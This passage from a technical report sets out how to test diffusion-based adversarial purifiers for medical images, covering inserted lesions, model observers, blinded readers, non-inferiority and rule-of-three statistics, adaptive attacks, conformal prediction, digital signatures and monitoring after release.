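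An overall score can improve even when a reader misses more lesions. When Asari and colleagues compared two reconstruction methods for brain MRI, one radiologist's combined score rose from 0.833 to 0.872 with the newer method. The radiologist's false alarms fell from 95 to 72, but the share of metastases found also fell, from 81.2% to 78.6%. That drop could be due to chance, but the combined score would not have shown it either way.

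Testers should report the counts separately for each lesion size and contrast, and at every purification strength the product can use. *Image quality evaluation in deep learning based CT noise reduction* describes a denoiser that blurred images more when contrast or radiation dose was low and when denoising was strong. Testers should also report results for children separately, because the FDA warns that developers can't assume a model designed for adults works equally well in children.

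Counting known lesions doesn't reveal changes elsewhere in the image. The program in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* could help find them by comparing the purified image with the unattacked original, patch by patch. It flags a patch if agreement with the original drops below a set value at too coarse a level of detail. Its developers, who work at the FDA, chose which level counts as too coarse using patches in which they had already identified hallucinations.

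Researchers tested a program that flags possible errors on two networks that sharpen CT images. The network with better scores for pixel error and similarity had more flagged patches, 901 of 12,032 compared with 787. One error made fat look like air, which radiologists treat as a warning sign when it appears in the wrong place. The program can miss errors and raise false alarms, so an expert should check what it flags.

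A diffusion purifier must be tested over repeated runs because its output varies. If it erases a lesion in 5% of runs, a single run will probably miss the problem, while 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance and report how often each lesion disappears and how the worst run turned out. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* uses a similar worst-case measure, scoring a set of reconstructions by the one farthest from the truth.

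Repeating runs on the same lesions doesn't replace testing more lesions. A hundred runs on each of 30 lesions give 3,000 results, but they are evidence about only 30 lesions.

### Inserting lesions of known size

Real scans rarely contain enough small, faint lesions, and doctors often disagree about which ones are real. Researchers therefore add artificial lesions to scans of real patients. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a program that does this for tiny calcium deposits in breast CT. It adds them to the scanner's raw data, so they pass through the same imaging process as the patient's anatomy. Maronnier, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-enhanced digital-BGO versus TOF PET/CT*, used 150 inserted lesions in a study of 30 patients. (PET scans show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body.)

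Inserting lesions into raw data is especially important when testing a purifier. A lesion pasted into the finished image may have unnatural edges or noise, and the purifier could remove it for that reason while preserving a real lesion of the same size.

We also propose pairing each scan with an otherwise identical copy that lacks the lesion. If testers purify both versions with the same random numbers, the difference between the outputs shows how much of the lesion remains. The purified copy also shows whether the purifier would have drawn a lesion there anyway.

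### Computed observers

Task-based assessment judges an image by how well someone can use it for a particular task, such as detecting a lesion. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which an observer chooses between two explanations of an image $g$:

$$H_0:\; g = b + n \qquad\qquad H_1:\; g = b + s + n$$

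Here $b$ is the background, $n$ the noise and $s$ the lesion. A model observer is a program that makes this choice. A linear observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a lesion if the sum exceeds a threshold. The widely used channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the image to a few bands of coarse and fine detail, roughly as human vision does. This lets it learn its weights from fewer images.

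FDA's catalog includes a CT test that uses this observer. Developers scan a water-like cylinder containing four faint discs. The discs range from 3 mm wide with a contrast of 14 Hounsfield units to 10 mm wide with a contrast of 3 Hounsfield units. About 200 pairs of images with and without a disc are enough for an estimate.

In *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, Kc and Zeng (2024) tested whether eight denoisers made discs easier to detect in simulated CT scans made with a quarter of the normal dose. None substantially improved detection, which remained worse than at the normal dose. On real patients' quarter-dose scans, however, six of the eight clearly improved the standard scores for pixel error and similarity.

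PEER, a group that represents public employees, and Xin He, who works at FDA, asked the agency to withdraw its test. PEER's *Information Quality Act Request for Reconsideration* (2026) calls the observer method "unfalsifiable and unreliable". FDA (2026) had already refused the original request, saying that scientists have used model observers for more than two decades and that hypotheses, rather than tools, need to be falsifiable. But it also wrote that the test alone can't support claims about particular patients or diseases.

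That limitation is serious for purifiers because, as with GE's phantoms, how a purifier changes a disc is little evidence of how it would change a tumor. Gifford (2026), in *Likelihood ratio for a binary Bayesian classifier under a noise-exclusion model*, adds that the choice of task and the need for training data can make a model observer's results less valid. Observer tests also cover only the task that testers chose, so they can miss hallucinations, which are hard to predict.

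Model observers are still useful for rejecting a bad purifier early because they take little effort to run. For the main test, the best computed observer is the diagnostic model that will read the purified images. It can read thousands of images with inserted lesions, and its errors are the ones that will affect patients.

### Blinded readers

Radiologists should read the images too if they will ever see the purified copies. The liver study by Njølstad and colleagues is a good model. Its blinded readers saw the scans in random order, and a third radiologist used each patient's earlier and later scans to establish which lesions were real.

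Readers can also mark different findings when they read the same image twice. In *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition FDG PET*, readers marked 125 suspected lesions on a set of scans and 111 when they read the same scans again. The second reading included only 80% of the lesions from the first, and a reading of denoised versions of faster scans included 70%. Without the repeat reading, one could easily blame the faster scan and denoising for the whole 30% loss. A test of a purifier should therefore have readers review some of the original images twice.

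Testers should record readers' confidence as well as their answers, because denoising can make readers more certain without helping them find more lesions. Faist, Gnesin and colleagues (2025), in *Lung lesion detectability on images obtained from decimated and CNN-based denoised PET/CT*, simulated scans with much less tracer. With 1% of the usual amount, readers called 33% of lung lesions positive, down from 66% on full scans, whether or not software had denoised the images. They were unsure about 43% of the lesions without denoising, but with it the unsure share stayed fairly stable as the amount of tracer fell.

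### How large a loss, and how many lesions

A non-inferiority test asks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. An ordinary test for a difference is weaker evidence that a method is safe to substitute, because a small study can find no significant difference simply from having too little data. *Image-domain deep learning denoising for low-dose chest CT* reports few significant differences but cautions that its results are not evidence of equivalence.

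Suppose a test includes $n$ lesions, of which the purifier loses $b$ and gains $a$. An approximate upper limit on the true net loss, with 95% confidence, is

$$\frac{b-a}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{a+b-(b-a)^2/n}}{n}$$

If 30 of 1,000 small lesions are lost after purification and 15 are gained, the net loss is 1.5 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of 2.6. The purifier passes if the margin is three points and fails if it is two. If only 100 lesions are tested, and three are lost and one is gained, the difference is far from statistically significant, but the upper limit is 5.3 points, so the purifier fails at either margin.

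The 30 losses need their own limit, in addition to the limit on the net loss, because a lesion gained in one patient doesn't help another patient whose lesion disappeared.

The number of lesions a test needs depends on assumptions that can turn out wrong. Njølstad and colleagues calculated that they needed 235 lesions for a margin of five percentage points, assuming that radiologists would find 95% of lesions on standard scans. The radiologists found 83%. By the usual formula for two separate groups, that rate would require about 700 lesions. A paired test can need far fewer if readings of the two versions of each image usually agree.

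Researchers have no agreed way to choose the margin. *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* used 5% for image noise and 0.2 points for quality ratings, while other studies have allowed 0.5 points. The CT study didn't measure how well radiologists detected blood clots, the purpose of the scans. For a purifier, a margin such as "at most one more missed nodule per 100 nodules under 6 mm" would have a clear clinical meaning.

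If the purifier erases nothing in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its true erasure rate. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains the rule to surgeons who report no complications. If the risk per case is $r$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

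If a purifier erases none of 300 lesions in a test, its true erasure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it erases none of 3,000, the rate could be as high as about 0.1%. In a hospital whose purifier processes 10,000 lesions a year, those rates would mean about 100 and 10 erased lesions a year.

The rule applies separately to each kind of lesion. If testers divide 300 lesions equally into nine groups, by three sizes and three contrasts, each group has about 33. Even if the purifier erases none of the lesions in a group, its true erasure rate for that group could still be as high as about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% in every group takes 2,700 lesions in total, which is a good reason to use inserted lesions.

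Lesions in the same patient aren't fully independent either, since a noisy scan may put all of them at risk. Njølstad and colleagues had about eight lesions per patient. With that many per patient and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, 300 lesions provide only about as much information as 125 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1% to 2.4%.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. If the true erasure rate is 0.1%, a hospital that uses an upper limit of 1% will overstate the harm tenfold and may reject a useful purifier. It should instead calculate the result for a realistic range of rates.

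### Attacking the whole system

The security test should use an adaptive attack on the purifier, the diagnostic model and any detector that selects which images to purify. As in Lee and Kim's tests, the attack should calculate how each pixel affects the final output.

Some purifiers block this calculation but may still be vulnerable to attack. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one with a processing step that stops the attacker from calculating how pixel changes affect the answer, and reports that the defense works about equally well against standard and adaptive attacks. That result is hard to interpret because, without the calculation, an attack can miss a perturbation that would have succeeded. Testers should also try replacing the blocking step with a similar one that allows the calculation, and using attacks that rely only on making small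 changes and observing the answer.

A simple way to check the attack is to remove the limit on pixel changes. The attack can then replace the whole image with a different one, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly.

The attacked images should contain the same inserted lesions as the clean ones, so that testers can count how many lesions the model misses under attack but detects after purification. Testers can also run an attack designed to make the purifier erase a lesion or add a false one.

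### When the gain is larger than the loss

Let $q$ be the share of images that attackers have altered, $c$ the accuracy that purification costs on clean images and $g$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. Purifying every image changes average accuracy by $qg - (1-q)c$, which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The 1.4% threshold for the lymph-node purifier comes from this formula, with $g$ = 69 points and an assumed $c$ of 1 point. If an adaptive attack reduced the gain to 30 points, the threshold would rise to 3.2%.

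The formula also gives the largest loss a hospital can accept. If attackers alter ten images out of 100,000 and $g$ is 69 points, purification gives a net benefit only if it loses fewer than about seven correct answers per 100,000 clean images. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to test about 43,000 clean images without losing a single correct answer to show this.

Accuracy can rise even when purification does more harm than good, because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer, and purifying clean images lowers the share of cancers found from 90% to 87% and the share of healthy patients with a false alarm from 10% to 9%. Among 100,000 patients, the model misses 30 more cancers but raises 990 fewer false alarms. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 91.0%, which would favor purifying every image even without any attacks. But if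 a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, purification does net harm equal to 2,010 false alarms.

Whether protection against attacks justifies that harm depends on whom the attacker targets. Suppose the model gets every attacked image wrong without a purifier, and the purifier restores the correct answer in the percentage of cases shown.

| Patients attacked | Answers restored | Attacked share at which purification breaks even |
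|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 70% | 1.4% |
| Only patients with cancer | 70% | 0.03% |
| Only patients with small cancers | 10% | 0.2% |

These figures are invented, but targeted attacks are plausible. Someone who wants to hide a politician's illness, harm a particular patient or win a lawsuit has no reason to attack images at random. A purifier that looks useless on average could still protect the targeted patients if it works on their kind of lesion, but an informed attacker will look for patients whose lesions it doesn't work on.

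A hospital can't estimate $q$ by counting known attacks, because successful attacks may go unnoticed. A detector doesn't solve this if it flags thousands of clean images for every attacked one. The hospital can still calculate the threshold and check whether any plausible attack rate reaches it.

### Uncertainty estimates for single images

Population tests can't show whether the purifier changed a particular patient's scan. One approach is to purify the scan several times and mark where the outputs vary. Variation is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* warns that such estimates can be unreliable and make realistic but false details look certain. It also shows mathematically that when several true images fit the same data, software whose outputs vary too little must get some small details wrong.

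Conformal prediction offers a statistical guarantee. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) describes the common "split" version, which works as follows for a purifier:

1. Take images with known clean versions, purify them and score how far each result is from the truth.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest score becomes the limit.
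3. For a new image, accept every possible clean image whose score is within that limit.

The accepted set then contains the true image at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any purifier, but a bad one makes the set too large to be useful. Choosing the score carefully keeps the set small.

The guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the first step. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, the method can fail for all of them and still meet its 90% target. If the score instead covers pixels individually and allows 10% to fall outside their ranges, a nine-pixel lesion can easily be among them. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the earlier ones, and an attacker can break that assumption. Testers could include attacked images in the first step, but the guarantee would then apply only to that mix of attacks.

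*CHEM* (2025) uses a related method to score hallucinations at different levels of detail. With 300 independent test images, its formula gives 95% confidence that the measured average differs from the true average by no more than about 8% of the score's full range. This is useful for comparing purifiers, but it doesn't guarantee that any one scan is free of hallucinations.

Other methods check the result against recorded data. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) builds a set of CT images that are statistically consistent with the scanner's measurements, and flags realistic reconstructions that fall outside it. A purifier's output could be checked against the received file in the same way. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most two grey levels and the purifier must also stay within two levels of the file, the output is never more than four levels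 from the clean image. A lesion more than eight levels brighter than its surroundings then can't vanish completely, even if it darkens by four levels and its surroundings brighten by four. The check can't guarantee that fainter lesions survive, and it fails if the attacker exceeds the two-level limit.

### Protecting images without changing their pixels

A purifier should also have to outperform defenses that can't erase anything from the image, such as digital signatures. The X-ray machine signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the computer that runs the diagnostic model checks the signature with the matching public key. Any later change to the image, even to one pixel by one grey level, makes the check fail. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures.

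Ordinary compression or resizing also breaks signatures, so the archive would have to verify the original signature, process the image and sign the new version. An attacker who controls the X-ray machine or steals its key can sign altered images. Signatures are less useful for an insurer, because a claimant controls the camera and can photograph a doctored print.

Access control limits who can change files in the archive, and encryption protects them on the network. Both also reduce ordinary risks such as data theft and ransomware, so a hospital benefits even if nobody attempts an adversarial attack. Neither stops an insider who has permission to edit images.

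A detector can send suspicious images to a radiologist instead of to a purifier. At a hospital that takes 100,000 images a year, a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about 1,000 readings a year, or three a day. A rate of 18%, which is implied by MedFedPure's rule, would add about 49 a day, and the hospital might reasonably prefer another defense. The hospital also has to read the flagged images promptly, or a false alarm could delay a patient's treatment.

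Adversarial training can make a model miss small findings too, so it needs the same paired test, with both the ordinary and retrained models run on each image. Its main advantage over a purifier is that the model's input is the same image the radiologist sees.

For hospital scans, signatures and access control are the better first choice, because they stop changes made after signing and alter almost no findings. A purifier makes more sense where images come from outside the hospital or where old equipment can't sign them. It only has to handle attacks that the other protections miss, so testers should measure its benefit with those protections in place.

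### Monitoring after release

A purifier that passes its tests can still fail later, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital should keep the original images and run the diagnostic model on the original and purified versions of a random sample, even if it already compares the two readings of flagged images. A radiologist can then examine the cases where the model's answers differ, without knowing which version produced which answer.

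Testing for erased findings takes a large sample. If 5% of X-rays show a nodule, the hospital needs about 60,000 X-rays to collect 3,000 with nodules and bring the upper limit on erasures down to 0.1%. Several hospitals could pool their results, but they should also keep separate counts for each scanner, because a problem with one scanner could go unnoticed in the total.

For a faster warning, a hospital could run a fixed set of test scans with inserted lesions through the system every week, outside patients' records, and compare the number of lesions found with the original result. It should repeat the full test, including the adaptive attack, whenever the developer changes the purifier, the detector or the diagnostic model. A later diagnosis can also reveal that the purifier erased a finding. If a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer after a clear reading, the hospital should run the diagnostic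 model on the original, unpurified X-ray to see whether it finds the nodule.
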